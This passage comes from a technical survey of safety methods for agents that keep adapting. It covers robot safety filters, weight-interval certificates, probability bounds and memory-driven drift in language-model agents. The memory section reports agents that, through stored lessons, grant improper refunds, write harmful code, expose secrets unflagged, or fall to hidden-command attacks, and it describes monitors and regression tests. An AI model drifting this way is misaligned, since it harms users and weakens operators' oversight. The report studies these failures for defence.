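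The researchers also tried a strict version that removes every action with a negative margin. The results were similar in most environments. They kept the soft version because a strict cutoff is sensitive to errors in the predictions.

Their theorem covers one step. After the agent takes an action, at least one of the next candidates has a margin no smaller than

current margin − cost prediction error − (sensitivity × state prediction error).

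If the margin is 3 and the error terms are 0.5 and 0.25, the next margin is at least 2.25. If the same errors recurred at every step, the guaranteed margin would fall to zero after four steps. The agent may also choose a different candidate with a worse margin. Kwon and colleagues state that the analysis does not certify that the closed loop is safe.

The table compares SCARED with and without the filter, averaged over the episodes of adaptation.

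| Environment | Reward, SCARED | Reward, with filter | Cost, SCARED | Cost, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden obstacles | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

On the grid and with Ant, the filter improved both reward and safety. With HalfCheetah, it cut the cost by 81% and the reward by 39%. The predictions of the next state were least accurate for this robot, which may have made the filter too cautious.

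With the Point and Car robots, the agent with the filter at first reached its goal sooner but had more collisions than SCARED. Its cost fell below SCARED's only in the third episode with Point and the second with Car. A good long-run average can hide these early collisions, as it can hide LocoFormer's early falls.

Kwon and colleagues' formulation of the problem permits this because it limits only the average expected cost over all episodes, while SCARED's limits the expected cost of every episode. For example, three episodes with expected costs of 9, 4 and 2 meet an average budget of 5, even though the first exceeds a per-episode budget of 5. When the researchers varied the budget, the filtered agent generally met the average limit, and its failures were mostly at budgets close to zero.

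### A filter on a physical quadruped

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter on a Unitree Go2. The walking policy takes target foot positions as input, and the filter changes those targets instead of the motor commands. It simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model. If it finds a collision, it searches hundreds of alternative footstep sequences for a safe one close to the original plan.

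The search is slow, so the filter plans about three times a second while the policy acts 50 times a second. More computation therefore did not always help. In simulation, the researchers compared three and six rounds of search with their best search method:

| Rounds of search | Planning time | Planned sequences with a violation | Time steps in contact with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 s | 9.1 | 28.6 |
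| 6 | 0.64 s | 6.5 | 45.8 |

The longer search found better plans, but the policy took about 32 actions during the search, so the plans were out of date by the time it finished. Evaluating only the plans would have favored the longer search, even though it was less safe. Most of the remaining contacts happened when a leg struck something in mid-swing or the policy took an extra step between the targets.

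On the physical robot, the filter moved footsteps into the gaps between small objects and steered the body around a box and a set of poles. All the hardware runs succeeded, though the paper does not report how many there were. The robot was tethered to an external computer, and the filter had to be given the shape and position of every obstacle beforehand. Shirwatkar and colleagues state that the method "lacks theoretical guarantees of optimality or safety."

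Shield-Loco's walking policy is memoryless, so these trials do not show how well a filter works with a policy that adapts. If a knee locked, the physics model would also have to change, or the filter would check footsteps as if the robot were undamaged. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, instead used a filter that learns from camera and laser data which walking speeds and turns are safe for a Unitree G1 humanoid. Li had to train the filter further on data from the real robot before deploying it.

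### When the policy and the filter share a mistake

A filter is most useful when it fails in different situations from the policy. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action in 5% of risky situations, and the filter misses 5% of dangerous actions. If the failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through in 0.25% of risky situations. If the same wrong estimate causes both failures, the figure can be as high as 5%, in which case the filter blocks none of the policy's dangerous actions.

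Both adaptive filters above are exposed to this problem. The adaptive shield feeds the same coefficients to the policy and to the prediction of the next state. In Q-Barrier, the policy and the cost predictions share an encoder.

Consider a wheeled robot that approaches a wall at 2 meters per second. Its stopping distance is

v² / (2μg),

where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. On a dry floor with μ = 0.8, the robot needs 0.25 meters to stop. On ice with μ = 0.1, it needs 2 meters. Now let the robot roll onto ice while its estimate still corresponds to a dry floor. The policy keeps its speed. A filter that uses the same estimate starts braking 0.25 meters from the wall, and the robot hits the wall at almost 1.9 meters per second.

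The adaptive shield's error allowance offers some protection because it widens when predictions start to fail. But a robot rolling at a steady speed learns little about friction, so the errors may stay small until it brakes. The initial distance check does not depend on the estimate, but it covers only the next step, and this robot is already in danger from 2 meters away.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) uses one estimate of traffic and sensor conditions to set both the driving policy and the safety limits of a simulated car merging onto a highway. Tomashevskiy states that the safety properties hold only if the estimate is accurate enough and a safe action exists. The experiments hardly tested what happens when the estimate is wrong, because the estimator read the conditions from the simulator. The design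 does include a useful warning sign. It divides the predicted rate of change in conditions by the agent's recent rate of adaptation, and tightens the safety limits when the ratio exceeds 1.

Engineers can reduce the shared risk by giving the filter its own sensors or by designing it for the worst plausible conditions. A filter designed for ice would always start braking 2 meters from the wall. This would prevent the crash but also slow the robot near every wall, even when the floor is dry.

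*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a compromise in which the designer writes down a model with limits on each unknown quantity and proves the filter safe for any values within them. During use, a separate module narrows the limits as observations come in, while the safety condition stays fixed. In the example, the filter would start with a friction coefficient anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8 and brake as if on ice until it had evidence of better grip. The module would also have to allow for friction that changes along the way. Otherwise, evidence from the dry floor would rule out ice just before the robot reached the ice patch.

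## Language-model agents whose stored experience changes their behavior

The agents in the previous section learn in context from a raw record of their own attempts. Agents built on large language models, such as coding assistants and customer-service bots, often keep written lessons from earlier tasks, which are more durable than that record. Although the model's weights stay frozen, an agent that refuses a request in March may carry out the same request in May because its written lessons have changed.

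### From a finished task to a stored lesson

When such an agent finishes a task, it has a record of its steps and some feedback, such as whether the program it wrote passed its tests. The model condenses these into a short lesson, and the software around the model saves the lesson in a memory, M. When a new task x arrives, the software picks out the stored lessons that best match it, M(x), and adds them to the model's input:

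y = π([x; M(x)]).

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that pair a frozen model with stored lessons in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The model receives three lessons at each step. One lesson from their simulated household agent is to find a lamp before trying to turn it on. An engineer can read every stored lesson, unlike the eight numbers in Rapid Motor Adaptation, but it is much harder to tell what the model will do differently because of them.

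### A coding agent, a service agent and a replication

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, three rounds of practice at repairing real software. The agent summarized its attempts as strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs, with and without the strategies in its input. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, while the share with an unsafe outcome rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of requests made with the strategies apparently ended in neither a refusal nor a working harmful program. This result comes from one model with one memory system, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the strategies' content from that of the longer input.

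The same researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memory lists past actions and the feedback they earned, and the agent then receives a new request. The feedback favors a shortcut, such as granting refunds to please customers, that would be wrong for the new request. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded unsafely in an average of 71.8% of cases with the memory and in none without it.

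Because the researchers wrote these memories by hand, the 71.8% measures how readily a model follows a misleading memory, not how often an agent would build one. In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built one itself. The researchers tested it on 10 queries every 10 rounds for 100 rounds. Its behavior was stable through round 50, and an inspector who tested it then would have approved it, but at round 60 it suddenly became much less safe. Between those two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

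*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. The two teams share several members, so this is not an independent replication. The table shows the share of unsafe responses, averaged across the four fields.

| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and a cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
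| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 57.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Average of all 11 | 12.5% | 66.4% | 53.2% |

Memory made 10 of the 11 models less safe. The instruction helped some of them a lot and others hardly at all. Shao and colleagues had similar results when they told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules. The coding agent's unsafe rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did perfectly on these 40 cases but drifted in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

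### Lessons from harmless tasks alone

Zhao and colleagues filled each agent's memory only with lessons from harmless tasks, then gave it harmful requests. In the main comparison, the memory was complete before the safety test began. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3. GPT-4o judged the outcomes, and the researchers report that its judgments correlated strongly with human judgments.

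| Safety test | Harmless tasks behind the memory | Harmful requests | Unsafe rate without memory, by model | Increase with memory, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use | 812 | 100 | 17% to 65% | 6 to 14 points |
| Other web tasks | 812 | 657 | 35% to 57% | 2 to 7 points |
| Simulated household | 269 | 269 | 16% to 30% | 3 to 12 points |

The unsafe rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and test. Some of the increases were small. Claude's unsafe rate in browser use, for example, rose from 17% to 23%, a difference of six requests that could be due to chance. But it is unlikely that all 21 rates rose by chance.

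In a second experiment, the agents kept adding lessons as they worked, and the researchers repeated the household safety test every 20 steps. Unsafe behavior rose early and then leveled off, and no model returned to its starting level. One agent, based on Qwen3-32B, continued on web tasks for more than 800 steps, and its unsafe rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. A three-point rise on a test of 657 requests is weak evidence that safety keeps declining, but the agent's safety did not recover.

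To find the cause, three annotators examined requests that an agent had handled safely without lessons and unsafely with them. In most of these cases, the lessons supplied either ordinary procedures or steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents learn how to proceed from lessons on completed tasks, but not when to refrain. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, allowing a plan that used to fail to run. Those agents had previously been too error-prone to do harm, so part of the measured drift is a gain in competence.

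### Length or content

Long inputs can make a language model less reliable regardless of their content. To test whether length explained the increase in unsafe behavior, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with an equally long addition to the agent's standing instructions. Averaged over five models, the unsafe rate in browser use was 41% at the start, 53% with lessons and 43% with the longer instructions. In the household setting, the rates were 23%, 30% and 23%. Length alone therefore had little effect. However, GPT-4o wrote the extra text as clarifications and constraints, which may themselves have made the agents more careful.

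*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison on newer models. Agents received either a transcript of an earlier session or a note that an agent had written about it. In some sessions, the user had said "you should prioritize speed here." With notes from these sessions, GPT-5.6 took more unsafe actions in all four comparisons. The smallest increase was from 18% to 30% and the largest from 7% to 29%. With the transcripts, its rate of unsafe actions stayed near the level without memory. Since the transcripts contained the same instruction, the difference must come from how the notes worded it. The user's word "here" limited the instruction to one task, but only 22% of GPT-5.6's notes on priorities and 6% of those by Claude models kept that limit.

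Once an agent's memory contains a bad note, the amount of other text stored with it can still affect the agent's behavior. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave software agents a note describing a workflow that would expose passwords or similar secrets, and surrounded the unchanged note with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of routine developer conversations. Exposures became more frequent as the conversations grew longer, in all seven combinations of model and agent platform. GPT-5.4 leveled off at 10% of the 20 test tasks on one platform but reached 30% on the other. No agent flagged the problem. The experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because the added conversations often concerned settings and services and may have made such material seem routine as well as distracting the model.

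### Memories that make an agent safer

Stored experience can also make agents more resistant to attack. Liu and colleagues let agents use Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, for 48 hours and rewrite their own core instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks with hidden commands on each. The attacks succeeded less often on every model. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 53% to 33%, but for two of the others only one fewer attack succeeded. The attacks probably succeeded less often because many posts on the site were about safety, including 34 of the 100 most popular.

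Designers can also choose lessons about hazards. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a household agent that learns, for example, to let food finish cooking before switching off the stove.

Zhao and colleagues mixed lessons from 50 harmful tasks into the memory of an agent based on GPT-4o. Lessons from completed harmful tasks made the agent steadily less safe. Lessons from refusals largely prevented this decline, even when stored alongside lessons from completed tasks, but they also made the agent refuse too much, so it succeeded at fewer harmless tasks.

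Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, tried to avoid this cost by attaching a written warning about possible risks to each lesson. Each lesson also has a usefulness score Q between 0 and 1, which determines how readily the agent retrieves it. After each task, the score changes by

Q_new = Q + α·c·(r − Q),

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, c is the lesson's estimated contribution, and α sets the speed of learning. With α = 0.2, a lesson at 0.5 that was fully responsible for a failure drops to 0.4. Cheng and colleagues report that TAME reduced the loss of trustworthiness while keeping task performance high. With GPT-5.2, it answered 14.6 percentage points more competition mathematics problems correctly than the best earlier method. But r measures only task success, so an unsafe lesson that works still gains priority. The protection depends on the model heeding the attached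 warning.

### Testing each new version of the memory

Counting incidents over time is a poor way to detect drift. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, from the period before the energy company collapsed. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, because the messages became more sensitive. The researchers therefore copied the agent's memory at intervals and ran the same 40 requests on each copy, without letting the agent save anything from the test. They also ran every request with no memory.

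An operator can use the same procedure as a regression test, a fixed set of cases that the agent must pass after every memory update. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends building the set from past failures and incidents, blocking updates that make results worse, and introducing the other updates in stages. These checks also slow useful updates, so the survey suggests making them stricter for agents with high-impact tools than for those that can only read. *BetaMem* (2026) automates much of the process for changes to an agent's memory rules. It alters only the rule that appears to have caused a failure, replays the old and new versions on the same cases, and publishes the change only after a staged trial.

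Regression tests protect only what they cover, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out. Even there, an agent that passes 40 out of 40 cases could have a true failure rate of about 7%. Small losses can also add up across updates. BetaMem compares each candidate with the current version and lets one of its measures worsen by a set tolerance. With a tolerance of one point, 20 updates could worsen that measure by 20 points. Comparing every version with the one originally approved, as the drift formula does, prevents this.

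The evaluator may also be too lenient. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports simulations of agents that each considered ten possible updates. With a strongly optimistic evaluator, a simple acceptance rule accepted harmful updates in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while a stricter rule accepted none. The stricter rule needed more data. With an unbiased evaluator, its power to detect real improvements was 53% with samples of 5,000 and 100% with samples of 20,000.

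Letting old memories expire is simpler. In the office tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, memory systems that searched widely through old material led to violations in roughly 30% to 50% of the test requests by the end, while one limited to recent exchanges stayed at 10% to 20%. These rates apply to the requests chosen for the test, not to everyday use. Expiry would probably not have stopped the drift that Zhao and colleagues found, because the drift began early and the agent retrieves three lessons no matter how many it has stored. Expiry also discards useful lessons. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a more selective rule that protects entries with a good record and leaves the others open to change. The rule reduced the average loss of earlier skills from 2.3% to 0.7%.

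Reviewers could have caught the lesson that refunds earn high ratings, but they would have had little reason to reject the advice about finding a lamp. The harm in that experiment came from many entries like the lamp advice. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks the retrieved entries together with the new request before the model responds. It caught 97% to 98% of violations, but its other scores imply that about half of its alarms were false.

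If an update causes harm, the operator can restore an earlier copy of the memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) tests whether this works by having an agent read a long series of events, return to an earlier version of its memory, and then answer as if the later events had never happened. Restoring the memory does not undo actions the agent took in the meantime, such as sending an email, so *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible actions beforehand and controlling them more strictly.

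### VEPA: formally checked updates to a guardrail

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) updates a runtime filter that allows or refuses an agent's actions, and leaves the agent's memory alone. A language model converts each proposed action into a record with eight fields, including the actor, data, recipient and authorization. The filter then applies explicit rules. For example, a rule might refuse any action that sends confidential data to someone outside the company.

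When feedback shows that the filter made a mistake, another language model proposes changes to the rules. A conventional program checks them in three ways:

- **Conflict:** No two rules may give opposite answers for the same record. A rule that allows everything managers send would conflict with the rule above, because a manager might send confidential data outside. The program rejects the change and returns the conflicting pair to the model.
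- **Regression:** The program replays cases that the filter used to decide correctly. From up to 30 candidates, it selects the one with the best balance between fixing mistakes and preserving correct decisions.
- **Evidence:** A new rule takes effect only when enough past cases support it. A rule with no counterexamples needs 13 supporting cases, and one with a single counterexample needs about 32. Later counterexamples can suspend it again.

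The evidence threshold is fairly low. Under the program's own statistical model, the chance that a rule with 13 supporting cases has an error rate above 5% is just under 50%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 cases. Nguyen and colleagues add that the evidence can look stronger than it is, because the rule may have come from some of the same cases that support it.

They tested the filter on recorded agent actions from three collections totaling 3,293 cases, with feedback on half of them. The comparison used only cases that VEPA's rules covered. VEPA scored 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong refusals and wrong permissions. LiSA and AGrail, two filters that store their lessons as ordinary text, scored 0.80 and 0.78. After updating, VEPA got 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA and 7.5% for AGrail. In a separate test that counted uncovered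 cases as errors, removing the program's checks on proposed rules lowered VEPA's score by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03.

VEPA guarantees that its active rules never contradict each other and that the same record always gets the same decision, but not that the decision is right. By the last round, the rules covered 80% to 89% of cases, depending on the collection, and the rest need a fallback such as a language model's judgment. If the eight fields cannot express a new danger, the rules cannot cover it until someone extends the format. Because a language model fills in the fields, text that misleads the agent might also mislead the filter. Engineers can reduce this risk by taking fields such as the type of action directly from the software's log.

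## SafeAdapt: weight updates confined to a certified region

VEPA checks a proposed rule before a guardrail can use it. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) offer a comparable safeguard for agents whose weights keep changing. They compute a range for every weight in advance and prove that a policy avoids a list of known mistakes if all its weights stay within these ranges. The agent can then learn by any method, as long as a program keeps its weights inside the ranges. Wilkinson and colleagues recommended much the same precaution for aircraft.

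The method addresses forgetting, which occurs because training on a new task changes the weights that handled the old one, and ordinary training does nothing to protect the old behavior. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that learns to drive in winter and must still cope with snow after a summer of further training.

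### Listing the safe actions

In the first phase, an engineer supplies a function that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. For an agent crossing a frozen lake, the function might mark any move toward an adjacent hole. A program applies the function to every action in every state. It keeps the critical states, which have at least one unsafe action, and records the safe actions in each.

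The list has to include states that the old policy never visited, because an updated policy may take a different route. The engineer needs to know which actions can cause harm, but does not need a full model of how the environment behaves.

### Finding the box

The second phase looks for a box around the trained weights in which every policy chooses a safe action in every critical state. Each weight w_i may vary by up to α_i in either direction:

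w_i,old − α_i ≤ w_i ≤ w_i,old + α_i.

The network assigns each action a probability, and the agent takes the most likely one. That choice is either safe or unsafe, with no intermediate values to guide a search. Anisimov and colleagues therefore use a smooth condition that guarantees a safe choice. In a state with M safe actions, their combined probability must exceed M/(M + 1). With three safe actions and one unsafe action, the threshold is 75%. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability of more than 25% and the unsafe action has less than 25%, so the agent chooses a safe action.

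This condition is stricter than necessary. For example, if a state has one safe action at 25% and four unsafe ones at 18.75% each, the agent would choose the safe action, but the state fails the check because the threshold is 50%.

SafeAdapt cannot test every combination of weights in a box, so it uses interval bound propagation, which calculates bounds layer by layer. Other verifiers apply this method to ranges of sensor readings or memory values, but SafeAdapt applies it to ranges of weights and uses an exact input.

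One neuron is enough to show the calculation. Suppose a robot brakes whenever

y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

is zero or more, and that braking is the only safe action when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1. Training has produced w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.4, so y is 1.6. Now let w₁ lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4, and w₂ anywhere between −0.4 and 1.2. The first term then lies between 1.2 and 2.8, and the second between −1.2 and 0.4. Their sum lies between 0 and 3.2, so every policy in the box brakes.

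This is also the largest possible box for the example. The lowest value of y is 1.6 − 2α₁ − α₂, so 2α₁ + α₂ can be at most 1.6, and the area is greatest when α₁ is 0.4 and α₂ is 0.8. The first weight has a smaller range because it multiplies a larger reading. Each additional critical state adds a condition, which can only shrink the box.

For a full network, the program maximizes the sum of log α_i, which is equivalent to maximizing the volume of the box. It uses a search method from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) that gradually adjusts the widths and raises a penalty whenever the safety condition fails. Because the search is approximate, a separate check then certifies the final box.

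### Clipping the updates

In the third phase, the agent trains on the new task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After each update, the program moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge. If an update proposes w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.7 in the example, w₁ becomes 0.6 and w₂ stays at 0.7. The proposed weights would also have made the robot brake, since 2 × 0.5 − 0.7 is 0.3. Keeping the weights inside the box preserves the safety proof but excludes many safe policies.

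The clipping works like projection in adaptive control, which keeps a drone's coefficients within a fixed interval. It differs from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common remedy for forgetting that discourages changes without forbidding them. EWC adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

new-task loss + λ · sum over i of F_i · (w_i − w_i,old)².

F_i estimates how much the old behavior depends on weight i, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Suppose that moving a weight by d adds g·d to the reward on the new task and k·d² to the penalty. Training settles at d = g/(2k), so a reward ten times as large moves the weight ten times as far. A box instead keeps the weight from moving past its edge, however large the reward is.

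A penalty can still work well in practice. The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes robot experiments that combined a penalty with safe reinforcement learning. The robots adapted with less forgetting and kept their average costs under control in the conditions tested.

### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode. The new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent earns 1 for each good apple and loses 1 for each poisoned one, and the new task rearranges the apples. The table gives averages over ten training runs on a 4×4 lake and a 5×5 apple grid.

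| Environment and method | Critical states with a safe choice, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before new training | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted learning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before new training | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
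| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted learning | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt kept every critical state safe and did as well on the new task as unrestricted learning. On the lake, unrestricted learning left 88% of the critical states safe, but the agent's route on the old task was unsafe in nine runs out of ten, because one unsafe choice makes the whole route unsafe. On the apple grid, agents trained without restriction chose badly in 7% of the critical states but never passed through those states, so every test episode looked safe and an engineer who only watched episodes would have missed the problem.

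The box preserved safety, but SafeAdapt's reward on the old task in Poisoned Apple fell by more than half, as it did with unrestricted learning. EWC might have preserved more safety with a stronger penalty, since the paper reports only one value of λ for each environment.

The researchers also tried three lakes of increasing size with the same network. SafeAdapt again kept every critical state safe, while EWC kept 67% to 79% safe and unrestricted learning kept about half safe. On the new task, all three methods succeeded every time on the 4×4 and 6×6 lakes. On the 8×8 lake, SafeAdapt's success rate dropped to 88%, while the others stayed at 100%. Ten runs that each succeed or fail cannot average 88%, but seven successes in eight runs rounds to 88%, so this result may leave out two runs.

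### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that after every update, the agent's preferred action in each critical state of the old task is one that the engineer listed as safe. It depends on several conditions:

- The states and actions are finite in number, so the program can check every critical state.
- Every critical state has at least one safe action.
- The original policy already meets the probability threshold.
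- The agent always takes its likeliest action.
- The engineer's function marks every unsafe action.

The certificate does not cover hazards specific to the new task. A hole that exists only on the new lake is not on any list, and the agent may learn about it by falling in. In Frozen Lake, each observation includes a marker for the current task, and the program computed the box from observations with the old marker, so the certificate does not apply to any observation the agent receives on the new lake. Once engineers know the new hazards, they can compute a second box and keep the weights within the overlap of the two boxes, but only if the policy is already safe on both tasks.

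The requirement applies only to the most likely action, so it doesn't cover exploration. PPO learns by sampling actions according to their probabilities, and a policy can pass the 75% threshold while giving an unsafe action a 24% chance. If the agent practiced on the old task during training, it could still take that action.

The requirement for a safe action is harder to meet outside a grid. An agent on the lake can always turn away from a hole, but a robot that rolls toward a wall at 2 meters per second may be unable to stop in time. By the last step every action leads to a collision, because the mistake happened several steps earlier. The engineer's function would have to mark that earlier action, which requires predicting the robot's motion. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the function from a runtime filter that looks further ahead.

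The old task can also change. If a new hole opens in the old lake, the list is out of date and the proof no longer covers the real lake. *Who Improves the Robot?* notes that the region of supported behavior may have to shrink as conditions drift, and that a robot must stop exploring if there is no available trial whose safety is supported.

### Why deeper networks get smaller boxes

In a deep network, each layer multiplies uncertain weights by the uncertain outputs of the previous layer. Suppose each layer has a single weight equal to 1, the input is 1, and the output must stay at or below 1.5. With one layer, the weight can rise by 50%. With two layers, each weight can rise by 22%, and with ten layers, by only 4%.

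That shrinkage reflects a real possibility, because the weights could all rise together. Interval bound propagation causes more shrinkage because, as with memory units, it bounds each value separately and so allows combinations that cannot occur. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that the bounds get looser with both depth and width, and that early layers contribute most to the looseness. In sufficiently deep networks, the early layers can be effectively frozen, so that only the last few can still learn.

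Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested text classifiers built on models from OpenAI and other companies, but they froze those models and certified only a final layer that sorts the output into categories such as hateful or not. SafeAdapt's networks have only two hidden layers, and the paper leaves the effect of network design on the size of the box to future work.

A large box can also be useless, because the search can enlarge it by giving room to weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights needed for the next task barely move. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the most useful boxes appeared early in the search, before the largest ones. In one test with handwritten digits, accuracy on the next task averaged 20% with an ordinary box and 73% when they used a sample of that task's data to decide which weights needed room. An engineer can do this only if they know the next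 task in advance.

Each further task shrinks the box. In the earlier method by Wołczyk and colleagues, each new box must fit inside the last one. Their network could still learn after 20 image-recognition tasks, but they warn that a very deep network or a very long series of tasks could reduce the box to nothing. Anisimov and colleagues tested only one change of task.

### SPoRt: limiting the change in each action's probability

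Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, limit how much the agent's behavior changes, whatever happens to its weights. They start from a base policy that chooses actions at random according to known probabilities. In every state, the new policy may make any action at most α times as likely as before:

new probability of a ≤ α · base probability of a.

With α = 1.01, an action that had a 10% chance can rise to at most 10.1%. If an update exceeds the limit, a program at each step replaces the proposed probabilities with the closest permitted ones.

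The resulting bound on risk follows from multiplication. The probability of a particular run is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each outcome. Only the action probabilities have changed, and each has grown by a factor of at most α, so the probability of a run of T steps has grown by at most α^T. Adding up all the runs that break a safety rule gives

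new risk ≤ base risk · α^T.

Suppose the base risk is 1 in 10,000 and α is 1.01. After 100 steps, the factor is 2.7 and the risk is at most about 2.7 in 10,000. After 1,000 steps, the factor is about 21,000, so the bound is above 100% and gives no information about the risk. The bound passes 100% at step 926, which a robot acting 50 times a second reaches in less than 19 seconds. To guarantee that the risk at most doubles over an hour, such a robot could make any action at most about 0.0004% more likely.

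The bound is usually far too pessimistic because it covers the case where every action leading to an accident becomes more likely by the full amount. If an accident depends on one bad choice and the probabilities of the other 99 actions stay the same, its risk rises by 1%, while the bound allows for 170%.

Cloete and colleagues measured the gap with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy showed with high confidence that its risk was at most 0.9%. To keep T small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and limited each run to 21 steps. At α = 1.12, the guaranteed upper bound on risk was about 10%, and the robot reached its goal only 2% sooner. At about 1.25, the guaranteed bound reached 100%, while 1,000 test runs supported a bound of about 2.5%. One version of the robot, trained with the limit in place,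 kept that measured bound even at α = 100. This is good evidence of safe behavior, but it comes from testing the new policy, and the formula was meant to give a bound before any such test.

SafeAdapt's guarantee does not weaken with time, because a policy that never prefers an unsafe action remains equally safe however many steps it takes. But the guarantee requires a finite world and a complete list of unsafe actions. SPoRt works with continuous sensor readings and needs only a way to tell whether a run broke the rule. Its basic bound assumes that the world behaves as it did when engineers measured the base risk. An extended version allows the world to change, as long as no combination of action and outcome becomes more than α times as likely. This version cannot cover a locked knee that produces previously impossible motions, because no finite α accounts for an outcome that had zero probability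 before.

### Policies that adapt without moving their weights

Confining the weights to a certified region does not restrict a policy that adapts through context. LocoFormer's weights stay fixed after deployment, so they would remain inside any such region even as the robot switched from walking on four legs to three. The same is true of language-model agents that become less safe because of the lessons they store.

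The braking example shows how this happens. Add a memory value m to the neuron:

y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + m.

When the memory is empty, m is 0 and y is 1.6, so the robot brakes. If past events have set m to −2, the same sensor readings and weights give a y of −0.4, and the robot keeps going. The certificate for the original box is still correct, but it covers only the case where the memory is empty.

An engineer could extend the certificate by treating each observation-memory pair as a separate state. If the memory is a single number between −1 and 1, the lowest value of y in the example becomes 1.6 − 2α₁ − α₂ − 1, so 2α₁ + α₂ can be at most 0.6. The largest box then has α₁ = 0.15 and α₂ = 0.3, less than half its earlier width in each direction. Real memories hold many more numbers, and the engineer would again have to work out which combinations are feasible.

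SPoRt's limit is easier to extend because it applies to the action probabilities, whatever caused them to change. An engineer could take a tested memoryless policy as the base and let the context shift each probability by a factor of at most α. The multiplication argument would still hold, although Cloete and colleagues did not test this use. But the robot would have little freedom to adapt. With α = 1.01, an action that the base policy takes 1% of the time could rise to only 1.01%, even if a broken leg had made it the only action that keeps the robot upright.

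## Laws and standards for products that change after approval

SafeAdapt and SPoRt both fix in advance how far an agent may change. Similarly, regulators now ask some manufacturers to describe planned changes so that an assessor can examine them before the product goes on sale. Most of these rules concern new software or new weights, and they are harder to apply to a product that adapts through its memory.

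Two hypothetical walking machines illustrate the difference. The first keeps training while in use, so its weights change. The second has frozen weights and adapts only through a memory of recent motion, as LocoFormer does. Both would be medical devices if they were powered exoskeletons that help patients walk, but machinery, subject to different laws, if they carried goods in a European factory.

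### Change control plans for US medical devices

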